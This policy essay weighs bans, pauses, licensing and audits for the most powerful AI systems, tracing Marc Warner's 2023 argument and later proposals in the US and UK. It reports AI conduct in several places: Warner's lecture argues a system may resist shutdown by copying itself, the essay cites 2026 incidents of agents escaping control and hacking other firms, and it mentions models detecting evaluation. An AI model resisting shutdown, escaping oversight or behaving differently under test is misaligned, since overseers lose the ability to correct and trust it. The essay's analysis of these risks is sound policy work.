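# Should the most powerful AI systems be banned, and what transparency and audits would have to come first?

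## Marc Warner's argument and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is about as capable as a human, or more capable, at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Many companies want to build one, and people disagree about what the law should do about it. Some want governments to ban such systems. Others want governments to license them. A third group would require developers to disclose what they are doing and admit outside auditors, but not to get permission before going ahead. A fourth would leave development lawful.

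In June 2023, Marc Warner, head of the British company Faculty AI and a member of the UK government's AI Council, told the BBC that governments may eventually have to ban some powerful AGI systems (*Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*). He said that AGI needed strong transparency and audit requirements and more built-in safety technology, and that the next six months to a year would require "sensible decisions".

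### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and compute

Narrow AI does one kind of job. Warner's examples were translating text and searching medical images for cancers. A Ditchley Foundation paper on UK AI strategy (2024) adds AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, and notes that narrow systems tend to be smaller and cheaper to train. ChatGPT is already much more general. It works in language, so the same program can write a short story, give medical advice or produce code for a cyberattack. Abrams (2023), writing for the broadcaster Michigan Public, gives that example and says that AGI colloquially means a system that can do most or all human tasks at a human level or better. Warner defined it more strictly, as a system at least as smart as a human at "essentially, every task".

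Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a November 2026 Common Dreams news report, also includes self-improvement, which is something the system does to itself rather than a measure of how capable it is. Warner's phrase "as smart or smarter" covers both AGI and superintelligence, so a ban on his terms could begin at human-level AI.

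A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UK government used a similar definition for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, comparing models with "today's most advanced". Because the comparison changes as new models are released, a model at the frontier in 2023 may be unremarkable three years later.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as adding two numbers. A developer can estimate the total before anyone knows what the finished system will be able to do, which makes it attractive as a legal measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

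### What Warner told the BBC

Warner thought that governments could regulate narrow AI much as they regulate existing technology. AGI was fundamentally new and would need different rules. His reasons, in the order in which he gave them apart from the second, which came a little earlier, were these:

1. Humans hold their position of primacy on the planet primarily because of their intelligence.
2. AGI systems are meant to be as smart as humans, or smarter, at essentially every task.
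3. Nobody in the world can give a good scientific justification of why such systems should be safe.
4. Building them therefore carries risk, though harm is not certain, and people should approach it with caution.
5. At the very least, there need to be strong limits on the compute that anyone can throw at them.
6. At some point governments may decide that "enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain complexity or a certain amount of compute.

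He added that this last decision belonged to governments and not to technology companies.

**The disputed step is from "not shown to be safe" (premise 3) to "may be banned" (premise 6).** A missing proof of safety is not evidence of danger, as Warner conceded in premise 4. Justifying a ban therefore requires two more premises. The first is that the possible loss is so large, or so hard to reverse, that the burden of proof falls on developers to show safety, not on regulators to show danger. The second is that no lesser measure would be enough. Warner addressed the first elsewhere, by signing a public statement on the risk of extinction. He did not argue for the second in the interview, and he named several lesser measures himself.

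So people who accept premises 1 to 4 can still disagree about what should follow. Someone who favours licences can reply that a regulator should withhold permission for each system until the missing justification is provided. A supporter of audits can reply that outside examination is how anyone would get that justification. Those who would leave development lawful can grant that nobody has a proof and still hold that a ban would do more harm than good. They can also dispute premise 3 directly, since Warner did not say how safe is safe enough, or what would count as a good scientific justification.

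Warner said there was a strong argument that governments *may* one day decide on a ban, which is a weaker claim than calling for one in 2023. The worry is about intelligence, but the limit would apply to compute or "complexity", and it is a separate question whether either measure would identify the right systems.

The BBC put two objections to Warner. The first was that concern about AGI distracts from harms that AI already does, such as bias in recruitment software and facial recognition. He replied that this was like being asked to choose between safe cars and safe aeroplanes, and that he wanted both. That seems right about what matters, but the objection is really about legislators' time, which his reply addresses less well. Cars and aeroplanes can both be safe partly because separate bodies oversee them, whereas in 2023 critics faulted the UK government's white paper on AI for not setting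 up even one dedicated watchdog.

The second objection was that too much regulation would put off investors and stifle innovation. Warner thought that the UK could gain a competitive advantage by encouraging safety. He called this a long-term bet that people need safety to get value from the technology, as they need working engines to get value from an aeroplane. The bet is plausible for products that customers have to trust, but it doesn't help defend a ban, because nobody gets value from a system that is illegal to build.

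### The Gresham College lecture

Six months later, on 27 November, Warner gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, 2023). In it he explained the reasoning that the interview had left out and expressed many doubts.

Warner began with a robot that he sends out for coffee. When he tells it to be quick, it smashes through the door. When he tells it to spare the door, it steps on the cat. When he protects the cat, it snatches a coffee from another customer, and when he forbids theft, it tries to brew one inside a burning kitchen. He then tells it that coffee is not that important if anything physical stands in the way, and it comes back with nothing because it is raining. Each new instruction fixes the last failure but leaves room for another, because the request relies on common sense that nobody has written down. Warner said that specifying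 an objective that contains all of that common sense is an unsolved scientific problem. The example makes premise 3 more concrete by illustrating how instructions can go wrong, but it is not an experiment and doesn't show how often they would.

He then responded to the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off, arguing that a working off-switch has to be designed in. Suppose that someone gives a very capable system the goal of reducing carbon in the atmosphere. People whose livelihoods depend on emissions have a reason to stop it. Even without malice, a system that pursues the goal single-mindedly therefore has a reason to prevent them from doing so, for instance by copying itself to every computer on the internet. Warner mentioned one proposed remedy, a system that stays uncertain about what people want and keeps checking with them.

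Warner also drew a map of AI with capability on one axis and generality on the other. A chess computer is capable and narrow. A person is very general and fairly capable, and ChatGPT is somewhat less general. Superintelligence sits in the top corner, at least as general as a human and much more capable. He advised thinking of superintelligence as a universal chess computer, an extremely powerful optimiser whose board is the whole world, and not as a god or a devil. He coloured a large region of the map green for AI that people have used for decades and that they understand and control. He wanted to move as fast as reasonably possible in that region, not least because the UK economy had barely grown since 2008. In the red region, people no longer understand or control the AI, and he left open whether anyone should enter it at all.

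Warner used compute as a rough way to compare machines with brains. He said developers were using a million times more FLOP in important training runs than they had ten years earlier. He put the most modern systems at roughly the amount of processing a human brain does in its first 18 years, but warned that estimates for the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Any number chosen for his "certain amount of compute" would be subject to the same uncertainty.

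Warner was more hesitant about regulation than one would expect from the interview. He said that governments struggle to regulate even housing and energy, and that poor regulation of a technology its own experts do not fully understand could make the problem worse. He looked for lessons in other industries and noted drawbacks to most of their approaches. Nuclear power stations must be shown to be safe before they are built, but critics say this requirement has kept out safer power and that more people die from coal's air pollution. Clinical trials keep harmful drugs off the market, but critics say patients die waiting. Banks must know their customers, which is very expensive and has not brought a matching fall in fraud. The only two approaches he mentioned without a drawback were the cybersecurity practice of paying outsiders to break in and the aerospace practice of investigating crashes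 to learn from them.

Nuclear power and medicines are the most relevant examples for the disputed step. Both industries already follow the rule that Warner's argument needs, under which anything not shown to be safe is not allowed. But regulators there grant permission case by case, which is closer to licensing than to a ban. And in both industries people at least know roughly how to demonstrate safety.

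Warner thought most of the disagreement came from two unknowns: how soon superintelligence will arrive and how easily people could get it to care about them. Pessimists expect it soon (two to five years, at the short end) and think getting it to care will be very hard. They favour strong regulation, a stop to most research and a single international research centre. Optimists expect it to take decades and think the problem is easier, so they want open research and wide deployment. Warner saw drawbacks on each side. Halting the spread of the technology leaves control of it with a select few, and countries in a joint research centre might run secret programmes. If the pessimists are right, wide deployment puts "superweapons into the hands of everyone".

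That covers two corners of a four-cornered grid. He proposed working out policies for every corner and choosing the portfolio that best protects against the downsides, but did not do this in detail. On design, he preferred that developers either build more general systems gradually, from parts they can test and understand, or move toward the red region only with mathematical guarantees of safety. He declined to choose whether caution called for openness or regulation.

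### Warner's position, then and since

The AI Council was an independent, non-statutory committee of experts that had advised ministers since 2019. Members "represent themselves as individuals", according to the UK government's *AI Council* page, so Warner's talk of a ban was his own and not official policy. The Council last met on 21 June 2023, less than a month after the interview, and Warner attended. According to the minutes, the AI Council's *Artificial Intelligence Council* (2023), members said the UK should aim to influence AI technologies before they are ready and released to the market. The minutes do not mention a ban. In July the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) notice announced that the members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would follow, alongside a new Foundation Model Taskforce to work on AI safety.

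Before working on AI, Warner held a physics fellowship at Harvard, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Dr Marc Warner*. He co-founded Faculty in 2014 to put AI to practical use, and its tools helped the National Health Service forecast demand during the pandemic. In March 2023, Faculty became OpenAI's first technical partner for integrating ChatGPT and other products into customers' systems (Faculty, 2023). Faculty therefore had a commercial interest in the idea that safety is profitable, which is a reason for some care with his reply about investors. His remarks about a ban are harder to explain by commercial interest, since a ban could have applied to OpenAI, the company's best-known partner.

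He had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories did not commit to any particular law.

The consulting firm Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed its purchase of Faculty and that Warner, who still runs Faculty, had become the group's chief technology officer. In a 2025 interview that one of Faculty's investors published in Phoenix Court's *Voices that Matter* (2026), he said his ultimate goal was "the safe, widespread adoption of AI". Since September 2026 he has also been involved in the kind of auditing he proposed in 2023, as Faculty leads a team of evaluators who are to work inside the AI developer Anthropic. He said in a statement for Accenture that the aim was AI that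 is "safe by design, not safe by accident". He did not mention a ban in the interview or the statement.

### Bans, pauses, licences and audits

A ban is a legal prohibition on building or using a class of systems, and it can be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. If the ban covers systems larger than any before, a company may not train one, whatever it promises. A pause is a temporary halt, meant to end at a date or when rules are in place. The two can overlap, because a ban with conditions that developers could soon meet is not very different from a pause, and a pause with no agreed way to end it may last indefinitely. Politicians also use both words together. After a Meta executive warned about superintelligence in November 2026, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

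Under a licensing regime, the company needs an authority's permission before it trains its system. The authority can refuse, and can withdraw the licence later. A transparency duty leaves the decision with the company but requires it to tell the public or a regulator about the system, its risks, safeguards or incidents. These measures are easy to combine. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, asked in October 2026 for licences for major training runs, independent auditors with meaningful access, and mandatory reports of incidents in which developers may have lost control of a system. Smaller laboratories could continue to operate under his scheme.

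An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a security hole in software or whether it hides its mistakes. Developers can run these tests themselves, but in 2023 the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce (formerly the Foundation Model Taskforce) wanted a neutral third party to develop them, to avoid "AI companies marking their own homework". An audit is broader and is done by an outside party, which examines a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against a stated standard and may consider evaluation results. Without a standard, the outside party can report findings but cannot say whether the developer passed.

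### What frontier systems can do in late 2026

When Warner gave his interview, companies were aiming at AGI. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude drove 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Anthropic's own post on measuring the pace of AI development gives under 1% for February. The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics, and said he had guided Claude through the argument. Nobody had yet checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported the claim on 23 November in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence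 on humans*. Alexandr Wang, the executive in that headline, had written the day before that superintelligence was arriving. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

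## The case for a ban

Warner's argument needed two further premises: that the possible loss is bad enough to put the burden of proof on developers, and that no measure short of a ban would be enough. Supporters of a ban have since argued for both. They say that nobody has a method for showing that a system smarter than people would stay under human control, and that if people lost control of one, they might never get it back. They also argue that a company in a race cannot stop alone without giving up its lead, so the law has to stop all of them. They conclude that anyone who wants to build such a system should first have to show that it is safe.

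The best-known version of this case is the Statement on Superintelligence, first released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and the public has agreed to it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the current, redated version of the institute's announcement, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (Barack Obama's former national security adviser), five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry also signed. The Center for AI Safety put the total at over 50,000. This range of signatories makes the proposal politically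 serious, though most of those named have no special authority on whether anyone can control an AI system.

### No known method of control

Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official who signed the statement, holds that such a technology "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. US Senator Bernie Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when their leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand it. His office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies, including one in July 2026 that involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents.

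These cases are good evidence that today's safeguards sometimes fail on today's systems. They do not show that nobody will ever find a method that works, but the case for a ban depends only on nobody having one now. Even a prominent opponent of a ban comes close to granting that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, which is a weaker claim than saying that a method already exists.

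The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, makes the stronger claim that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. That doesn't follow from the institute's announcement, which defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Whether people could control such a system is the point in dispute.

### A loss that people could not undo

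Most technologies improve because engineers investigate failures and change the design. Supporters of a ban think this would not work for superintelligence. As Warner argued in his lecture, a system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from interfering. If it also plans better than they do, it may succeed, and then nobody can correct the mistake. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome on the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

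There is less evidence that a loss of control could be permanent than there is for the premise about control. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, but it did discover it. Sanders has compared the danger to Chernobyl and to a global pandemic, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported, but humanity survived both. The claim of permanence therefore still depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

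That reasoning may be enough, if the stakes are as high as supporters think. A ban is worth having when

reduction in the probability of permanent loss × size of the loss > cost of waiting.

If the loss is everyone's life, even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long wait. But the same reasoning would justify banning anything that someone can imagine causing extinction, so supporters also need to show that the probability is more than speculative. Russell answers that the developers themselves say their technology has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". That admission is telling, but it rests on the developers' judgment rather than a measurement of the risk.

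Amodei disputes the other quantities. He points to great benefits that waiting would delay, and he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A ban that only some countries obeyed might reduce the probability of disaster very little, or even increase it. Supporters of a ban answer the point about benefits better than the point about rivals. A government can lift a ban later, and meanwhile people can use what the writer Yuval Noah Harari calls "controllable AI tools". Harari thinks superintelligence is "completely unnecessary". This is plausible for problems that narrow systems have already solved, such as predicting the structure of proteins. But nobody knows how many other problems such systems can solve, and people who die waiting for a cure also suffer an irreversible loss.

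### Companies in a race

Sanders's office collected the companies' promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the office, none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote the ban bill with Sanders, told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

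"None" is now too harsh, because a company can slow down alone. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But six weeks is short in a race that has lasted years, and Amodei's remark about authoritarian states shows how competition discourages companies from going further. He did add that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

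Employees of AI companies seem to doubt that their employers can pace AI development alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

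This premise is probably the best supported of the three. If companies cannot stop alone, that is a reason for binding rules, but those rules could be a licence or a compulsory waiting period rather than a ban. The premise also applies to countries. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

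### The burden of proof

Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that might kill everyone, and denies that it calls for a ban "in the usual sense". On this view, such a requirement is normal and AI is an exception. Casar says cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

One objection is that no technology could pass such a test, because nobody can prove a negative. If the inventors of the car had needed to show in advance that it would never harm anyone, there would be no cars. Bengio's wording is open to this objection. He wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through malicious use, and even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives don't meet that standard.

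Supporters reply that the burden is narrower and lower than the objection assumes. It applies to superintelligence, not to AI in general. Several signatories quoted by the institute want AI tools for medicine or other practical problems, and Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems. The statement's standard is a broad consensus among scientists, which is less than proof. New medicines and nuclear power stations already face this kind of burden, and some meet it.

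So the objection fails against the statement's standard, though it succeeds against Bengio's. A harder problem is that drug makers pass the test by trying a drug on a few people before selling it to everyone, whereas the statement's signatories want to prohibit *development*, which would rule out the equivalent of the trial. They have a reason, since a system that can escape may do so from the laboratory, and the agents in the July incident were at OpenAI and not in customers' hands. But scientists would then have to reach their consensus by extrapolating from weaker systems. If they doubted that weaker systems were a reliable guide, as many people who fear superintelligence do, a ban meant to be conditional could become permanent.

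### Why a lesser measure might not be enough

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued on 30 November that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their argument supplies the second premise that Warner's needed.

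A regulator who cannot tell whether a system is safe could in principle refuse every application, which would make licensing work like a conditional ban. Westover and Sheffield's argument therefore depends on a prediction that unsure officials will approve applications under pressure from rich companies. They may well be right, but ignorance is also a problem for a ban, because somebody has to decide which systems it covers and when scientists know enough to lift it.

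### Conditional and permanent bans

The argument so far supports a conditional ban. If superintelligence should be prohibited because nobody can show it to be safe, the reason for the ban disappears once somebody can. A permanent ban needs a further premise, such as Fry's claim that control is impossible, or the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore's view that creating such machines is immoral as well as dangerous. Bengio signed the same statement as Fry and Moore, but he speaks of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence".

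The statement also requires the public to agree. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether this is OK. This is an argument from consent, so it would apply even to a system that scientists agreed was safe. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or who would measure its agreement.

The institute sponsored a US poll and released it with the statement. In Hardin's account, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These figures deserve caution because the announcement gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of respondents, and the sponsor was campaigning on the issue. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred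 from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% could include people with no opinion and people who want superintelligence soon, but under licence. The 64% figure is more useful to supporters of a ban, though it shows support for a conditional one.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the statement had no details on how to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Sanders and Casar have since tried to do so.

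### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

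The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match people. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons.

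The House bill would impose a pause on other advanced systems, which it identifies mainly by training compute. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The sponsors are therefore proposing a licensing regime for systems the permanent ban doesn't cover, and Westover and Sheffield's doubts about case-by-case approval apply to it.

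The pause has no end date, and its length would depend heavily on the administration in office. A president who disliked it could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and issuing minimal rules, while one who liked it could take years to staff the department and write the rules.

The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

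Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

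Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, among them Scholz and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse it; he credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Banning recursive self-improvement

Other politicians want to prohibit recursive self-improvement, the process by which companies might arrive at superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed,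 a senator-elect from Michigan, has published a framework that would ban superintelligence as well as recursive self-improvement.

This approach is attractive because inspectors could look for the process inside existing companies, without waiting for a superintelligence to appear. It also fits the worry about control, since people have less time to check each system if machines are designing the next one. But AI already does part of the work, as Anthropic's figure of 26% indicates, so a legislator would have to say how much is too much. Khanna's plan would go further than a ban on the practice, because it covers models that are *capable* of self-improvement, whatever their developers use them for.

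Amodei proposes a speed limit instead, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called such waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A milder bill from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have the government's standards institute track AI self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for self-improvement. The choice between these measures and a ban depends largely on whether people watching the process would notice trouble early enough to stop it.

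### Prospects after the midterm elections

The Sanders-Casar bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee in early November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors must reintroduce theirs in the next one. Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

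He will find a friendlier Congress. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau et al.). Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*).

A ban still lacks the votes to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump would probably veto a ban, since his administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are also not united behind a ban. Several of them are promoting narrower bills, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee on AI to protect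 their own jurisdictions.

Voters have not clearly asked for a ban either. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate fear of superintelligence from complaints about electricity bills. Voters did pass more than 40 measures, but those restricted data centers.

### The British bill

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Bills introduced this way seldom pass without the government's help.

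Three days later, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing". That request may matter more than the bill, because a British ban would not bind the American companies that do most of the frontier work in the United States.

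The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill was due to have its second reading, its first full debate, on 13 November.

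## The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing and of a ban agree that developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they go ahead, but disagree about what should happen when a developer claims to have done so. Under a ban, no developer can go ahead until the legislature changes the law. A licensing authority can examine each company and system and approve those that pass, so society keeps their benefits. If a report alarms officials, they can also refuse permission instead of hoping that the company changes its mind.

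### How a licence would work

A licensing law first has to define who needs a license. Anthropic suggested thresholds in June 2026, in a regulatory framework written mainly for the US federal government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A university that trained one very large model would probably not be covered.

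The law also has to specify what is being licensed. If it is the developer, the licence works like a bank's. Officials check that the company has competent staff, secure computers and sound procedures, and the company may then build many systems without asking again. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the US Senate in July 2023, recommends licensing providers in this way and registering hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. The weakness of licensing only the company is that a well-run company can still build a dangerous system.

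If each large training run needs a licence, officials can step in before a dangerous system exists. But they have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, because the system has not yet been trained and cannot be tested. A release licence lets them test the finished system, though by then the company may have been using it internally for months. A release licence would not have prevented the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, since the agents involved were still inside the company. A law could require permission at more than one of these stages, but this would cause more delay.

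Before training, the applicant could describe its planned compute and security, and the results that would make it stop. Before release, it could submit test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's framework would have developers publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card for each high-risk model, describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. Anthropic proposed these as disclosures, but a licensing official could assess the same documents.

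The reviewer could be a government agency. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also suggests "regulatory markets", in which the government authorises private organisations to evaluate models and inspects their work. Private evaluators may find it easier to hire experts than an agency would. But if developers can choose and pay their evaluators, lenient ones will attract more customers, so the quality of the reviews would depend heavily on how strictly the government inspected the evaluators.

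A licence usually comes with conditions. The authority might require the company to protect the model's trained parameters from theft, admit embedded evaluators, limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents within a deadline (15 days in Anthropic's framework). If the company breaks a condition, or if someone discovers a new danger, the authority can suspend or withdraw the licence. The company can then switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies if it has published the model's parameters.

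A licence differs from a veto in what happens if officials do nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas one subject to a veto may go ahead unless officials object and justify the objection. Both let a government refuse, but only a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Warner's argument requires.

### The comparison with aircraft

Aircraft certification is the model that Amodei recommends, and it shows what a mature regime looks like. In the United States, a new airliner goes through these steps before and after it carries passengers:

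1. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA decides which safety standards apply, and it writes special conditions for novel features that the existing standards don't cover.
2. The manufacturer demonstrates that the design meets each standard, using analysis, ground tests and flight tests. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it may fly at all.
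3. The FAA issues the type certificate. It separately approves the factory's production system, and every finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.
4. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer has to report certain kinds of failure. The FAA can order inspections or repairs, ground the fleet, or suspend or revoke a certificate.

The standards are demanding and often numerical. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance treats as a chance of roughly one in a billion per flight hour. The special conditions are also relevant to AI because they let the regulator respond to a new technology without waiting for a new law.

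Certification can still go wrong. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. Westover and Sheffield expect this kind of failure from case-by-case approval of AI. But because regulators knew where every aircraft was, they were able to ground the fleet within days of the second crash, and the aircraft returned to American service only after 20 months of investigation and changes.

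The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. Engineers can estimate a chance of one in a billion because they know how the parts of an aircraft work and how often they break. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, and Russell told the Senate that the internals of deep learning systems are "largely impossible to understand". Some AI systems, unlike aircraft, may also behave differently when they are being inspected. Shrivastava's *Speed to safety* reports that Bengio has said frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

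Aircraft certification is also based on the assumption that a design is dangerous mostly in flight. A prototype airliner can't do much damage while it is still in the factory, but an AI system that can attack computers may do so during training. Permission to train is therefore closer to aviation's experimental certificate than to its type certificate. A law that copied only the rules for passenger service would leave out the safeguard that the experimental certificate provides.

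AI regulators would also have much less time than aviation regulators. An application to certify a large airliner remains valid for five years, while Amodei says that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even a one-year review could outlast the model's commercial life. Finally, certification mainly addresses malfunction, but two of the risks that worry Amodei, cyberattacks and biological weapons, also come from people deliberately misusing a system that works as designed. Aviation deals with malicious people through other means, such as airport security.

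Amodei writes that, perhaps relatively soon, the most powerful systems may come to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He would then consider stricter measures, but he doesn't want legislators to adopt them yet.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing became a prominent proposal on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could also take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. His proposal would let a government refuse permission, but he left open where the threshold should be.

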